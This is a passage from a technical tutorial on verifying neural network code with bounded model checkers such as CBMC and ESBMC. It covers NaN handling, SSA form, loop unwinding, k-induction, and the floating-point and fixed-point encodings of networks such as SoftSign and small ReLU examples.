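A floating-point variable can hold infinity or NaN ("not a number") as well as ordinary numbers. Results too large for the format become infinity, and operations without a meaningful result, such as infinity minus infinity, give NaN. An unrestricted nondeterministic float can take any of these values.

Any comparison with NaN using `<`, `<=`, `>`, `>=` or `==` is false, and only `!=` is true. Two conditions that look equivalent can therefore behave differently:

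| Statement | Effect if the value is NaN |
|---|---|
| `assume(x >= 0.0f && x <= 1.0f)` | excludes the input |
| `assume(!(x < 0.0f) && !(x > 1.0f))` | admits the input |
| `assert(y[1] > y[0])` | fails |
| `assert(!(y[0] >= y[1]))` | passes |

A direct translation from VNN-LIB produces the form in the last row. If a fault in the network turned a score into NaN, this assertion would pass even though the network had not produced a meaningful classification. The robustness harness above uses the safer form, which fails unless class 1 has definitely won.

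How the network handles NaN also matters. Suppose the harness had no `assume`, and both inputs were 3 × 10³⁸, close to the largest single-precision number. The products 2x₁ and −3x₂ overflow to plus and minus infinity, and their sum is NaN. The C function `fmaxf` returns the other argument when one is NaN, so `fmaxf(u, 0.0f)` returns 0. The score of class 1 is infinity, and the check passes. A ReLU can also be written as `u < 0 ? 0 : u`, which Sena and colleagues use in one of their examples. This version gives the same results for ordinary numbers, but it passes the NaN on, so the comparison is false and the check fails. The original harness avoids this problem because its bounds exclude NaN and infinity and keep the sums small.

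SoftSign returns NaN for an infinite input because it divides infinity by infinity. Without the calls to `isfinite`, a verifier could refute monotonicity with that input alone, and the engineer would learn nothing about rounding. NaN is sometimes the correct result, however, and several NeuroCodeBench properties check that logarithms and square roots return it for negative inputs.

### Checks that need no written property

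Some behaviors are errors in any program, so a verifier can check for them without a specification. The verifier inserts its own assertion before each risky operation. For example, before the program reads `W[i][j]`, the verifier asserts that both indices lie within the array. Before an integer division it asserts that the divisor is not zero, and before an access through a pointer it asserts that the pointer refers to valid memory. It can also check that the result of signed integer arithmetic fits in its type.

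Suppose the inner loop of `dense_relu` ran while `j <= 2` instead of `j < 2`. In the first row, the extra step would read `W[0][2]`. This is outside the row, and the value stored there is the first weight of the second neuron. The program would probably not crash, but it would add a wrong term to the sum. The robustness assertion might still hold, but a bounds check would report the error. In 2023, Manino and colleagues noted that invalid memory accesses and arithmetic overflows can also expose sensitive data or corrupt the system that runs the network.

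In a plain dense layer, these checks add little work because the array indices do not depend on the input. They add more if the code looks up its activation function in a table, because the index then depends on the neuron's sum. Floating-point division by zero needs its own checks, since it normally gives infinity or NaN and does not stop the program. CBMC has separate options to check for NaN results and floating-point overflow.

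An engineer has to know which of these checks were active to interpret a "safe" verdict. The command line that Sena and colleagues publish for their 2021 experiments switches off the same three checks as in their 2019 study (array bounds, invalid pointers and division by zero) and makes ESBMC assume that every memory allocation succeeds. These results therefore also concern the networks' outputs and not memory safety, even though the networks used lookup tables for their activation functions. NeuroCodeBench does not measure how well a tool finds memory errors in neural network code either, because its tasks require a tool to determine only whether the program can reach `reach_error`, and the competition's rules forbid tasks that contain undefined behavior.

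## Symbolic execution and static single assignment form

A bounded model checker translates the network and its harness together into a single logical formula. CBMC and ESBMC do this in much the same way because ESBMC began as a modified CBMC. Cordeiro, Fischer and Marques-Silva (2009), in *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking for Embedded ANSI-C Software*, kept CBMC's front end and rewrote the last stage to produce formulas for SMT solvers. ESBMC's developers have since replaced or extended almost all of the shared code (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026, in the survey *ESBMC*), but the main steps are still the same.

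### From C to a GOTO program

The tool first parses the C file and works out the type of every variable, including its width in bits. It then translates each function into a simpler form, a GOTO program. C has many constructs that control the order of execution, such as `if`, `switch`, `for` and `while`. A GOTO program has only one, a jump that can carry a condition. A ReLU written with an `if` becomes:

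```
    IF !(u < 0) THEN GOTO 1
    u = 0
1:  return_value = u
```

The jump skips the assignment unless u is negative. The last line replaces C's `return` with an ordinary assignment, so the later stages have fewer kinds of statement to handle.

CBMC also inserts the assertions for its built-in checks at this point. It then treats the overflow check in the absolute-value example by Kroening and colleagues like any assertion the engineer wrote.

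The tool then goes through the GOTO program once, starting at `main`. It steps into each function call, which has the same effect as copying the function's body into the caller. It unwinds the loops and builds the formula as it goes.

### Running the program on symbols

Sena and colleagues illustrate the translation with a program of three neurons, which looks like this with slightly condensed code:

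```c
int main() {
    _Bool x = nondet_bool();
    _Bool y = nondet_bool();

    int a = 2*x - 3*y;
    a = a < 0 ? 0 : a;                  /* ReLU */
    int b = x + 4*y;
    b = b < 0 ? 0 : b;                  /* ReLU */
    int f = 3*x + y;
    f = f < 0 ? 0 : f;                  /* ReLU */

    assert(a <= 2 && b <= 5 && f <= 4);
}
```

The neurons a and b have the same weights as in the small network from the earlier sections, but the inputs are now Boolean, so only four input combinations exist. The third neuron, f, takes x and y directly as inputs rather than adding a and b after their ReLUs. For x = 0 and y = 1, f is 1 while a + b is 4.

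An ordinary run of this program needs concrete inputs. With x = 1 and y = 1, the line `a = 2*x - 3*y` stores −1 in a. In symbolic execution, the tool replaces the input values with symbols, x₁ and y₁, that stand for any permitted value. The same line then stores the expression 2x₁ − 3y₁.

The tool cannot simply copy the program's assignments into a formula, because a C variable can change its value. The program assigns a twice, once for the weighted sum and once for the ReLU. For x = y = 1 the formula would have to say that a is −1 and also that a is 0, which is a contradiction. Static single assignment (SSA) form avoids this by giving the variable a new name at each assignment:

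```
x1 = nondet0
y1 = nondet1
a1 = 2*x1 - 3*y1
a2 = ite(a1 < 0, 0, a1)
b1 = x1 + 4*y1
b2 = ite(b1 < 0, 0, b1)
f1 = 3*x1 + y1
f2 = ite(f1 < 0, 0, f1)
assert a2 <= 2
assert b2 <= 5
assert f2 <= 4
```

The if-then-else term ite(c, p, q) equals p if the condition c is true, and q otherwise. Every name now has a single value throughout a run, so each assignment can be read as a mathematical equation and the lines could appear in any order.

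A ReLU written as `if (a < 0) a = 0;` gives the same result with one extra step. The tool records the assignment in the body of the `if` as a2 = 0, along with its guard, the condition a1 < 0. Where the two branches meet again, it adds a3 = ite(a1 < 0, a2, a1). Later statements refer to a3 whichever branch the program took.

Arrays work similarly. In an example by Cordeiro and colleagues, a program writes to one array element if x is zero and to another otherwise. The formula represents each write as a new array that differs from the old one in one position, and an ite term selects between the two new arrays. This short program produces seven properties: the programmer's assertion, and a lower and an upper bound check for each of the three array accesses.

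### The formula and its solution

The tool sorts the SSA lines into two groups. The constraints C describe what the program computes:

C = (x₁ = 0 ∨ x₁ = 1) ∧ (y₁ = 0 ∨ y₁ = 1)
 ∧ a₁ = 2x₁ − 3y₁ ∧ a₂ = ite(a₁ < 0, 0, a₁)
 ∧ b₁ = x₁ + 4y₁ ∧ b₂ = ite(b₁ < 0, 0, b₁)
 ∧ f₁ = 3x₁ + y₁ ∧ f₂ = ite(f₁ < 0, 0, f₁)

The properties P state what should hold:

P = a₂ ≤ 2 ∧ b₂ ≤ 5 ∧ f₂ ≤ 4

If the harness contains an `assume`, the tool adds its condition to the constraints. It then passes C ∧ ¬P to the solver, where ¬P means that at least one bound fails: a₂ > 2 ∨ b₂ > 5 ∨ f₂ > 4.

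With only four inputs, we can check the formula by hand:

| x₁ | y₁ | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ | f₁ | f₂ | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | true |
| 0 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | true |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | true |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | true |

P is true in every row of the table, so C ∧ ¬P is unsatisfiable and the program is safe. No bound could be tighter, because a₂ reaches 2, b₂ reaches 5 and f₂ reaches 4. b₁ and f₁ are never negative, so their ReLUs have no effect. Sena and colleagues remove both ReLUs before solving the formula.

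If the assertion required f ≤ 3 instead, the formula would have exactly one solution, with x₁ = 1 and y₁ = 1. The solver returns a value for every name in the formula, including intermediate ones such as a₁, which is −1 here. To turn these values into a readable counterexample, CBMC goes through the SSA assignments in order and prints those whose guards are true. The engineer can then follow the failing run line by line, as in a debugger.

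The solver works on the formula itself rather than building a table like this one, which would need trillions of rows for the robustness harness in the previous section. By default, CBMC reduces all arithmetic to operations on single bits and calls a SAT solver. The overflow check on the absolute-value function became 203 clauses over 221 Boolean variables, which the solver handled in about four milliseconds.

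### Separate paths or one merged formula

Some symbolic execution tools follow each path through the program separately instead of merging branches. KLEE, a widely used tool that works on compiled code, is one of them. For each path, it stores the current values of the variables as expressions, along with a path constraint, the list of branch conditions that led there. When a branch depends on symbolic input, KLEE creates a new state for each feasible direction (*Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery*, 2026).

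In the three-neuron program, the ReLU of a would split the execution into two paths, assuming that the compiled code contains a branch there. On the path where 2x₁ − 3y₁ is negative, a is 0, and on the other it keeps its value. The ReLUs of b and f cause no further splits because neither sum can be negative. The tool follows two of the eight conceivable paths and calls the solver separately for each.

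In general, n ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ paths, though geometry usually keeps the number lower. Over the real numbers, a layer of 256 neurons with eight inputs can divide the input space into at most about 4 × 10¹⁴ regions with different combinations of active neurons, far fewer than 2²⁵⁶. That is still too many paths to follow one by one, and a second layer can subdivide each region.

With merging, n ReLUs add only n ite terms. *Symbolic Computation via Program Transformation* (2018), comparing CBMC with KLEE, notes that CBMC keeps one formula for the whole set of reachable states. Merging works best when two states differ in only a few variables, as Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016). ReLUs are especially easy to merge because their two sides differ in just one variable. The merged path constraint is that a₁ is either negative or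 not, which is always true, so the tool can drop it.

Merging moves the case splits described in the first section into the solver. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that, in the worst case, a standard SMT solver still tries every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. But unlike a tool that follows paths in program order, the solver can choose which ReLU to split first, and when it finds that two choices contradict each other, it can record this and skip every other combination that contains both.

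Merging can also make ordinary software harder to analyze. Baldoni and colleagues report that it shifts work to the solver, which can have difficulty with formulas that contain many alternatives. *State Merging with Quantifiers in Symbolic Execution* (2023) reports that the merged expressions can grow unmanageably large in real-world programs. This growth is less likely in a ReLU network, where each merge adds one short term.

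Another option is to analyze only some of the paths. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) translates ReLU networks into simple programs and symbolically executes selected paths, such as the one a particular training image takes. Along a single path, each ReLU is fixed as either active or inactive, so the network reduces to a linear function that is easy to analyze. The results apply only to inputs that follow the same path, but a robustness proof usually has to cover many paths.

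### Unwinding loops

The three-neuron program has no loops, but the code from a converter usually does. The tool replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, each inside an `if` that checks the loop condition. With two copies, the inner loop of `dense_relu` becomes:

```c
int j = 0;
if (j < 2) {
    u += W[i][j] * x[j];  j++;
    if (j < 2) {
        u += W[i][j] * x[j];  j++;
        /* end of the last copy */
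    }
}
```

The loop counter never depends on the input, so the tool knows its value at every point and can evaluate the conditions itself. The `if` statements disappear and only the arithmetic remains. For the first neuron, whose bias is 0 and whose weights are 2 and −3, the SSA form is:

```
u1 = 0
u2 = u1 + 2*x0
u3 = u2 + (-3)*x1
y0 = ite(u3 < 0, 0, u3)
```

Each addition has its own line and uses the result of the previous one, so the formula preserves the order of operations in the C code, which determines the rounding.

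CBMC can often find how many copies of a loop it needs, even if the loop may stop early, as long as a constant limits the number of iterations. Other loops depend on the data, such as a binary search through an array of 16 elements. CBMC's simplifier cannot find a limit for this search, so Kroening and colleagues set one of 6 by hand. The limit counts how often the program evaluates the loop condition, including the last time, when the condition is false. A loop that runs while `i < 100` therefore needs a limit of 101, and the loops in `dense_relu` need 3.

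If an engineer sets the unwinding limit by hand, some runs may continue past it. To handle them, the tool can place either an unwinding assumption or an unwinding assertion after the last copy of the loop body. An unwinding assumption discards every run in which the loop has not ended by that point. With an unwinding assertion, the tool reports a failure if such a run exists. When all unwinding assertions hold, the formula covers every possible run, so a "safe" verdict no longer depends on the limit.

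If the loop limit is too low, the tool can report a neural network as "safe" whatever its weights are. In a network with layers of 256 neurons, every run repeats the loop 256 times. If an engineer sets a limit of 10 with unwinding assumptions, the tool discards every run before it reaches the assertion. In most other software, some runs finish within the limit, and the tool still checks those. A contradictory `assume` produces the same kind of empty success. An unwinding assertion would expose the low limit, but CBMC's documentation treats these assertions as an option, so an engineer should check that they are on.

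CBMC can also leave out both statements and continue after the last copy. In a network, this would drop some neurons or some terms of a weighted sum. Kroening and colleagues warn that the tool may then report runs that the original program cannot produce.

Cordeiro and colleagues use the term completeness threshold for the number of repetitions that covers every run of a program. They write that for complex software they can often guarantee a property only up to a smaller bound, because the formulas become too large and too hard to solve. A feedforward network's layer sizes are constants in the code, so the threshold is easy to find and full unwinding gives a complete proof. The tool can still run out of time or memory on large networks, in which case the verdict is inconclusive.

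### Endless loops and k-induction

Recurrent networks feed their output back in as input. The Hopfield networks in the benchmark by Manino and colleagues run for one to four time steps, a number fixed in advance, so the loop over time unwinds like the loop over a layer. The result is the same as for a deeper feedforward network.

The exceptions are networks that read sequences of any length and controllers that run until someone switches them off. Kroening and colleagues give an example of such a controller, a function that runs inside a `while(1)` loop and controls the climb of an unmanned aircraft. They unwind the loop six times to generate test inputs, but no number of copies of the loop body would cover all its runs, since the loop never ends. Other loops end but are far too long to unwind. *Counterexample-Guided k-Induction for Fast Bug Detection* (Gadelha, Cordeiro and Nicole, 2017)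 gives a loop of a few lines that would need about four billion copies.

To prove by induction that a statement holds for every natural number, one shows that it holds for the first number and that whenever it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. The same method can prove that a property holds for every repetition of a loop. In k-induction, the second step may assume that the property held for the last k repetitions instead of only the last one, which makes that step easier to prove.

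Rocha, Ismail and colleagues (2015), in *Model Checking C Programs with Loops via k-Induction and Invariants*, describe a version for C programs. Starting with k = 1, the tool performs up to three checks:

- The base case searches for a violation within the first k repetitions. This is ordinary bounded model checking with unwinding assumptions, and if it finds a violation, the program is unsafe.
- The forward condition uses unwinding assertions to check whether every run ends within k repetitions. If so, the base case has already covered all the runs, and the program is safe.
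- The inductive step starts from an arbitrary state, assumes that the property holds for k repetitions in a row, and checks that it also holds after the next one. If it does, the program is safe however long it runs.

If none of the checks is conclusive, the tool increases k by one and repeats them. The forward condition can prove a feedforward network safe once k is large enough. It can never succeed for a `while(1)` loop, so proving a program with such a loop safe requires the inductive step.

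To write the inductive step as a formula, let s₁, s₂ and so on be the states of the program at successive repetitions. Let φ(s) mean that the property holds in state s, and T(s, s′) that one repetition leads from s to s′. The solver must show that this formula is unsatisfiable:

φ(s₁) ∧ … ∧ φ(sₖ) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ, sₖ₊₁) ∧ ¬φ(sₖ₊₁)

The formula does not require s₁ to be a state that the program can reach, because the tool assigns a nondeterministic value to each variable that the loop changes.

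A small recurrent unit with a delay shows why it can help to look back more than one step:

```c
float p = 0.0f, q = 0.0f;
while (1) {
    float x = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
    __VERIFIER_assume(x >= 0.0f && x <= 1.0f);
    float r = fmaxf(0.5f*p + 0.5f*x, 0.0f);   /* one ReLU neuron */
    p = q;
    q = r;
    assert(p <= 1.0f);
}
```

The neuron averages p and the new input. The program stores the result in q and, one repetition later, in p. Both variables start at 0 and every input is at most 1, so p never exceeds 1.

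With k = 1, the inductive step fails because it assumes only that p ≤ 1. The solver can therefore choose a state with p = 0 and q = 5, and the next repetition copies q into p, which violates the property. The program can never reach this state, so the counterexample is spurious. The tool therefore cannot report a bug from a failed inductive step alone.

With k = 2, the step succeeds because the property now has to hold for two repetitions in a row. Since q moves into p in the second repetition, q must have been at most 1 at the start, which rules out the spurious state. One repetition later, p receives the average of its original value and an input. Both are at most 1, so their average is too, and rounding cannot push it above 1 because single precision represents 1 exactly.

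An engineer or a separate analysis could also supply the missing fact, q ≤ 1, as an invariant, which is a condition that holds at every repetition. The proof would then work with k = 1. Rocha and colleagues generated invariants automatically with the compiler tool PIPS and solved more tasks with them than without them.

Induction requires a lot of computation, however. Gadelha and colleagues write that the inductive step requires the most of the three checks, because the solver has to search states that the program would never enter. Errors that appear late are also slow to find. In one of their test programs, the standard algorithm took 43 minutes to find an error that appeared after 1,024 loop repetitions. A variant that also searches backwards from the error took 15 minutes, although they had adapted the test programs for it by hand. The loops in those programs contained only a few simple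 statements, whereas in a neural network controller, each increase of k adds another copy of the whole network to the formula.

According to Dantas and colleagues, ESBMC, CPAchecker and 2LS support k-induction, but CBMC does not. *Interval Analysis in Industrial-Scale BMC Software Verifiers* (2024) describes how ESBMC keeps increasing the bound until it finds a violation, finds a proof through unwinding assertions or k-induction, or runs out of resources. A proof's reliability depends on a correct implementation, and a fault in ESBMC's k-induction once caused wrong "safe" verdicts on neural network code.

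### How large the formula becomes

The largest reinforcement learning network in NeuroCodeBench 2.0 controls an aircraft that has to rejoin its leader in formation. *PREMAP* (2024) describes its inputs and outputs. The eight inputs give the position, heading and velocity of the two aircraft, and the eight outputs score four rudder settings and four throttle settings. Between them are two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons. Every neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, so the operations are easy to count:

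| Layer | Multiplications | ReLU terms |
|---|---|---|
| 8 inputs to 256 neurons | 2,048 | 256 |
| 256 neurons to 256 neurons | 65,536 | 256 |
| 256 neurons to 8 outputs | 2,048 | 0 |
| Total | 69,632 | 512 |

If each sum starts with the bias, the formula contains as many additions as multiplications. The property adds only a few comparisons between outputs. By contrast, 512 ReLUs have 2⁵¹² conceivable combinations of active and inactive states, a number with 155 digits.

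The formula stays this small partly because SSA form names every intermediate result, so a neuron in the second layer can refer to the 256 results of the first layer by name instead of repeating their calculations. If the tool wrote each output as one long expression in the eight inputs, every neuron in the second layer would repeat the first layer's calculations, and every output would repeat the second layer's. The formula would then contain at least 4.7 million multiplications.

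The solver can freely choose only the eight 32-bit inputs, 256 bits in total, which determine every other value. But it has to reason through long chains of arithmetic to connect these bits to the outputs, and the network has 136 multiplications for every ReLU. A method that handles ReLUs well but multiplications poorly will therefore have difficulty with this network.

Building the formula can be a bottleneck. Manino and colleagues measured ESBMC's memory use on ReLU networks of increasing size, with a limit of 15 minutes of processor time per task. Memory use rose with network size at first, but dropped sharply for networks with more than about 6,000 parameters. They suspect that ESBMC ran out of time on the larger networks during symbolic execution, which typically needs less memory than solving. If they are right, the solver may never have received the complete formula for those networks.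 The formation-flying network has about 70,000 parameters, well above the size at which memory use dropped.

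## Fixed-point and floating-point arithmetic in the formula

The SSA equations in the previous section contain ordinary plus and times signs. Before a solver can work on them, the tool has to fix what those signs mean, and for numbers with a fractional part it has three options. Take the line `u3 = u2 + (-3)*x1`, which adds the last term of a neuron's weighted sum. It can become any of these:

```
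real numbers:    u3 = u2 - 3*x1
fixed point:     u3 = u2 + ((-192 * x1) >> 6)
floating point:  u3 = fp.add(RNE, u2, fp.mul(RNE, -3, x1))
```

With real numbers, the line is a linear equation because the weight is constant. In the fixed-point version, each variable is a bit-vector that holds a whole number of 64ths. The weight −3 becomes −192, and the shift by six places rescales the product. The floating-point version uses an SMT theory in which `fp.add` and `fp.mul` round their results as IEEE 754 requires. RNE stands for "round to nearest, ties to even", the usual default.

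### Speed against precision

Real arithmetic is usually the fastest option but the least faithful. In 2009 experiments by Cordeiro and colleagues, most conditions took less time to solve with integers or reals than with bit-vectors. But a formula over integers or reals does not model wraparound, so their tool lets the engineer choose the encoding with a command-line option.

For years, bounded model checkers also used fixed-point arithmetic in place of floating-point arithmetic. *Continuous Verification of Large Embedded Software using SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking* (2009) calls full floating-point arithmetic too heavyweight for the method and approximates it with fixed-point numbers. This approximation can change the verification result. In *An Efficient Floating-Point Bit-Blasting API for Verifying C Programs*, Gadelha, Cordeiro and Nicole (2020) give a short program that adds the doubles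 0.1 and 0.2 and asserts that the sum equals 0.3. The assertion holds in the fixed-point formula but fails on every run on a machine with IEEE arithmetic, where the sum is about 0.30000000000000004.

CBMC still offers this substitution through its `--fixedbv` option. According to the CProver manual's *Floating Point* page, the option turns `float` and `double` into fixed-point types, with half the bits on each side of the point. If the deployed code uses floats, the verdict applies to a program with different arithmetic.

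### What a floating-point multiplication costs

Most solvers handle the floating-point theory by bit-blasting: they rewrite each operation as a circuit of single bits and pass the result to a SAT solver. Brain, Schanda and Sun (2019), in *Building Better Bit-Blasting for Floating-Point Problems*, describe the classical design, which copies the stages of a hardware floating-point unit. A single-precision multiplication goes through four of them:

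1. Unpack: split each number into its sign, exponent and 24-bit significand.
2. Operate: multiply the significands, which gives a 48-bit product, and add the exponents. If the product is 2 or more, shift it by one place and increase the exponent.
3. Round: keep the top 24 bits, and use the rest to decide whether to round up. Then check whether the exponent still fits.
4. Pack: put the parts back together, or output infinity, zero or NaN in the special cases.

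Multiplying the significands enlarges the formula the most. Brain (2021), in *Further Steps Down The Wrong Path*, counts the clauses that each operation adds. A clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. Adding two 32-bit vectors takes 448 clauses, while multiplying them by the school method, which adds up one shifted copy for each bit, takes 16,960. By the same count, multiplying 24-bit significands takes about 9,500.

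Multiplying by a constant weight takes fewer clauses, because only the weight's 1 bits contribute a copy. Multiplying by 3, which is 11 in binary, needs a single addition. Trained weights are rarely so simple, and if about half of a weight's bits are 1, the significand multiplication still takes nearly 4,000 clauses. The 69,632 multiplications in the previous section's formation-flying network would alone produce roughly 270 million clauses before simplification, compared with 203 for the absolute-value function. Brain sketches further savings, such as computing 127x as 128x − x, which replaces six additions with one subtraction.

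Multiplication is also hard for reasons other than the size of its encoding. After a SAT solver fixes some bits, it deduces others that follow from them. Addition has compact encodings that let the solver find every such bit. Brain argues that multiplication probably has none, because with such an encoding a solver could deduce two large primes from their product. The solver therefore has to guess more often when it reasons backwards from a neuron's output to its inputs.

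Floating-point addition also needs a sizeable circuit. The circuit has to shift one significand by a distance that depends on both exponents, and if two nearly equal numbers cancel, it has to locate the leading 1 again. Brain and colleagues point out that treating every class of number and every rounding mode separately would split one addition into 125 cases. A floating-point weighted sum repeats the alignment and rounding for every term, whereas a fixed-point sum needs only integer additions.

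### Differences between solvers

Brain and colleagues built SymFPU, a library of these circuits that keeps numbers unpacked between operations, which should suit long sums. With SymFPU, the solver CVC4 solved the most problems in nine of eleven benchmark sets. Gadelha and colleagues instead moved the conversion into ESBMC, so that it could also use solvers without floating-point support. With one of these solvers, Boolector, ESBMC verified more programs correctly than it did using the built-in floating-point support of Z3 or MathSAT.

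An earlier evaluation of ESBMC found that native support did better than bit-blasting, but Dantas and colleagues report the opposite. The term "native" may be misleading, since Z3 and MathSAT also mostly convert to bits internally. Brain and colleagues conclude from their comparison that implementation quality can matter more than the choice of technique.

Tests found tens of thousands of wrong answers, caused by hundreds of bugs across the existing solvers. If the circuit handles a rare case incorrectly, an unsafe program can get a "safe" verdict, and the error would not be visible in the C code.

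The formula also depends on settings outside the source code. The CProver manual states that its tools round to nearest by default and never merge a multiplication and an addition into one step. Many processors have a fused instruction that computes x·y + c with a single rounding, and a compiler may use it for a neuron's sum. For the compiled program to match the formula, an engineer using GCC has to turn off fusing with `-ffp-contract=off`.

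### SoftSign: a function that decreases only in floating point

The floating-point encoding can find cases where rounding breaks a property that holds over the real numbers. For positive x, the SoftSign function x/(1 + |x|) equals 1 − 1/(1 + x), so in real arithmetic a larger input always gives a larger output. Manino and colleagues give a single-precision counterexample in which the C function returns 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

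The cause is the addition in the denominator. Neighbouring single-precision numbers are 2⁻²⁰ apart between 8 and 16, and twice as far apart between 16 and 32. Adding 1 to a number just above 15 gives a result above 16, so the exact sum may need one more binary digit than the format can hold.

The larger input is 15 + 3·2⁻²⁰. Adding 1 gives 16 + 3·2⁻²⁰, which lies halfway between the representable numbers 16 + 2·2⁻²⁰ and 16 + 4·2⁻²⁰. Ties round to the number whose last binary digit is 0, which is 16 + 4·2⁻²⁰. The numerator is then 3·2⁻²⁰ above 15 and the denominator 4·2⁻²⁰ above 16, so the quotient falls below 0.9375 and rounds to 0.9375 − 2⁻²⁴.

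Working through the neighbouring inputs gives a zigzag:

| x | 1 + x, exact | 1 + x, rounded | SoftSign(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15 + 1·2⁻²⁰ | 16 + 1·2⁻²⁰ | 16 | 0.9375 + 2⁻²⁴ |
| 15 + 2·2⁻²⁰ | 16 + 2·2⁻²⁰ | 16 + 2·2⁻²⁰ | 0.9375 |
| 15 + 3·2⁻²⁰ | 16 + 3·2⁻²⁰ | 16 + 4·2⁻²⁰ | 0.9375 − 2⁻²⁴ |
| 15 + 4·2⁻²⁰ | 16 + 4·2⁻²⁰ | 16 + 4·2⁻²⁰ | 0.9375 |

Even adjacent inputs can violate monotonicity, as the second and third rows show. Rounding toward zero would not help, because that pair still fails.

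A solver using real arithmetic would prove the assertion `f(a) <= f(b)`, even though the C program violates it by only about 0.00000006. Manino and colleagues note that determining whether such errors grow into something harmful requires reasoning about the code of the entire network.

### The fixed-point format ⟨k, l⟩

Small devices often use fixed-point arithmetic because it needs only integer operations. The format ⟨k, l⟩ has k bits for the sign and integer part and l bits for the fraction. The machine stores a number X as the integer X·2ˡ in two's complement. In ⟨5, 3⟩, for example, 3.25 becomes 26, or 00011010. *Verifying Fixed-Point Digital Filters using SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking* (Abreu, Cordeiro and Filho, 2013) gives the range as −2ᵏ⁻¹ to 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 2⁻ˡ. The representable numbers are evenly spaced, 2⁻ˡ apart, so rounding to nearest changes a value by at most half that.

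C has no standard fixed-point type, so Sena and colleagues replace each arithmetic operation with a call to an operational model, a C function that reproduces what the device would do. Simplified models for addition and multiplication in ⟨4, 6⟩ could look like this:

```c
#define K 4                              /* sign and integer bits */
#define L 6                              /* fractional bits */
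#define FXP_MAX ((1 << (K+L-1)) - 1)
#define FXP_MIN (-(1 << (K+L-1)))
typedef int32_t fxp_t;                   /* the value times 2^L */

fxp_t in_range(int64_t v) {
    assert(v >= FXP_MIN && v <= FXP_MAX);   /* overflow check */
    return (fxp_t)v;
}

fxp_t fxp_add(fxp_t a, fxp_t b) {
    return in_range((int64_t)a + b);
}

fxp_t fxp_mult(fxp_t a, fxp_t b) {
    int64_t p = (int64_t)a * b;          /* 2L fractional bits */
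    return in_range(p >> L);             /* drop the last L */
}
```

To multiply 1.5 by 2.25, the program multiplies 96 by 144 and gets 13,824. Shifting right by six places leaves 216, which represents 3.375. The intermediate variable must be wider than the operands because the product of two n-bit numbers can need 2n bits, as MathWorks' *Rules for Arithmetic Operations* notes. The shift rounds down on common compilers. Adding `1 << (L-1)` to `p` before the shift would round to nearest.

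Fixed-point additions are exact unless they overflow, so the order of a sum normally doesn't affect the result, unlike in floating point. Rounding happens only in the products and in the conversion of inputs and weights. Song and colleagues built these models into QNNVerifier, which lets the user choose k and l but requires the same format throughout the network.

The model must also define what happens on overflow. Abreu and colleagues either treat it as an error, as above, or let the result wrap around. They demonstrate the check on a digital filter that halves its previous output and adds the new input, much like a neuron with feedback. In ⟨2, 4⟩, whose largest number is 1.9375, a constant input of 1 produces 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and 1.9375. The next value should be 1.96875, which the format cannot represent. If the multiplication rounds to nearest, the next output is 2, which overflows.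 With wraparound, the device would store −2, and a ReLU would then output 0. If the multiplication rounds down, the output stays at 1.9375 and never overflows.

### One input, three answers

The small network from the first section, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂), is an example from Sena and colleagues, who require its output to be at least 2.7. At the input (0.749, 0.498) the exact output is 2.745, so the property holds. They report that with 4 integer and 6 fractional bits the output drops to 2.6867, which violates the property.

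The value 0.749 equals 47.936/64 and 0.498 equals 31.872/64, so the conversion must round both. The weights are whole numbers and cause no further rounding.

| Conversion of the inputs | x₁ | x₂ | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Output | At least 2.7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (real numbers) | 0.749 | 0.498 | 0.004 | 2.741 | 2.745 | yes |
| Truncated | 47/64 | 31/64 | 1/64 | 171/64 | 172/64 = 2.6875 | no |
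| Rounded to nearest | 48/64 | 32/64 | 0 | 176/64 | 176/64 = 2.75 | yes |

The published figure of 2.6867 is not a multiple of 1/64 and is probably a slip for 2.6875, or 172/64, so the example appears to use truncation. A device that rounds to nearest would pass the same test with the same weights and number of bits. If the assertion compares fixed-point numbers, the limit of 2.7 also needs conversion. Truncation makes the limit 172/64 as well, and the output then satisfies the assertion.

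The format ⟨4, 6⟩ therefore does not fully specify the arithmetic. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) defines a fixed-point arithmetic as a set of numbers together with a rounding mode and an overflow mode.

### Verdicts from 6 to 32 bits

Sena and colleagues tested how the number of bits affects verification on two small networks. The Iris network classifies flowers into three species from four measurements. It has layers of 4, 7 and 3 neurons with hyperbolic tangent activations. The Vocalic network was trained on the vowel images from the 2019 study and has layers of 25, 10, 4 and 5 neurons with sigmoid activations.

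The team first found the largest values the neurons could reach, which were 23.3 for Iris and 53.9 for Vocalic. Avoiding overflow therefore requires 6 integer bits for Iris and 7 for Vocalic. They then checked 27 robustness properties for Iris and 25 for Vocalic at every word length up to 32 bits. The properties used boxes of different sizes around typical inputs.

Ten of the Iris properties changed verdict at least once, and the other 17 were safe throughout. Seven Vocalic properties switched between safe and unsafe, and nine more alternated only between unsafe and a timeout. These are some of the switches:

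| Property | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Iris setosa, box of 50% of the input range | 6, 7 and 32 bits | 8 to 31 bits |
| Iris versicolor, 40% | 6, 8 and 12 to 32 bits | 7 and 9 to 11 bits |
| Iris virginica, 40% | 6, 8, 9 and 11 to 32 bits | 7 and 10 bits |
| Vowel A, box of side 20 | 7 to 13 bits | 14 to 32 bits, with timeouts at 17 and 20 |
| Vowel I, side 10 | 7 to 9 bits | 11 to 32 bits, with a timeout at 10 |
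| Vowel U, side 20 | 7, 8, 10 and 12 to 32 bits | 9 and 11 bits |

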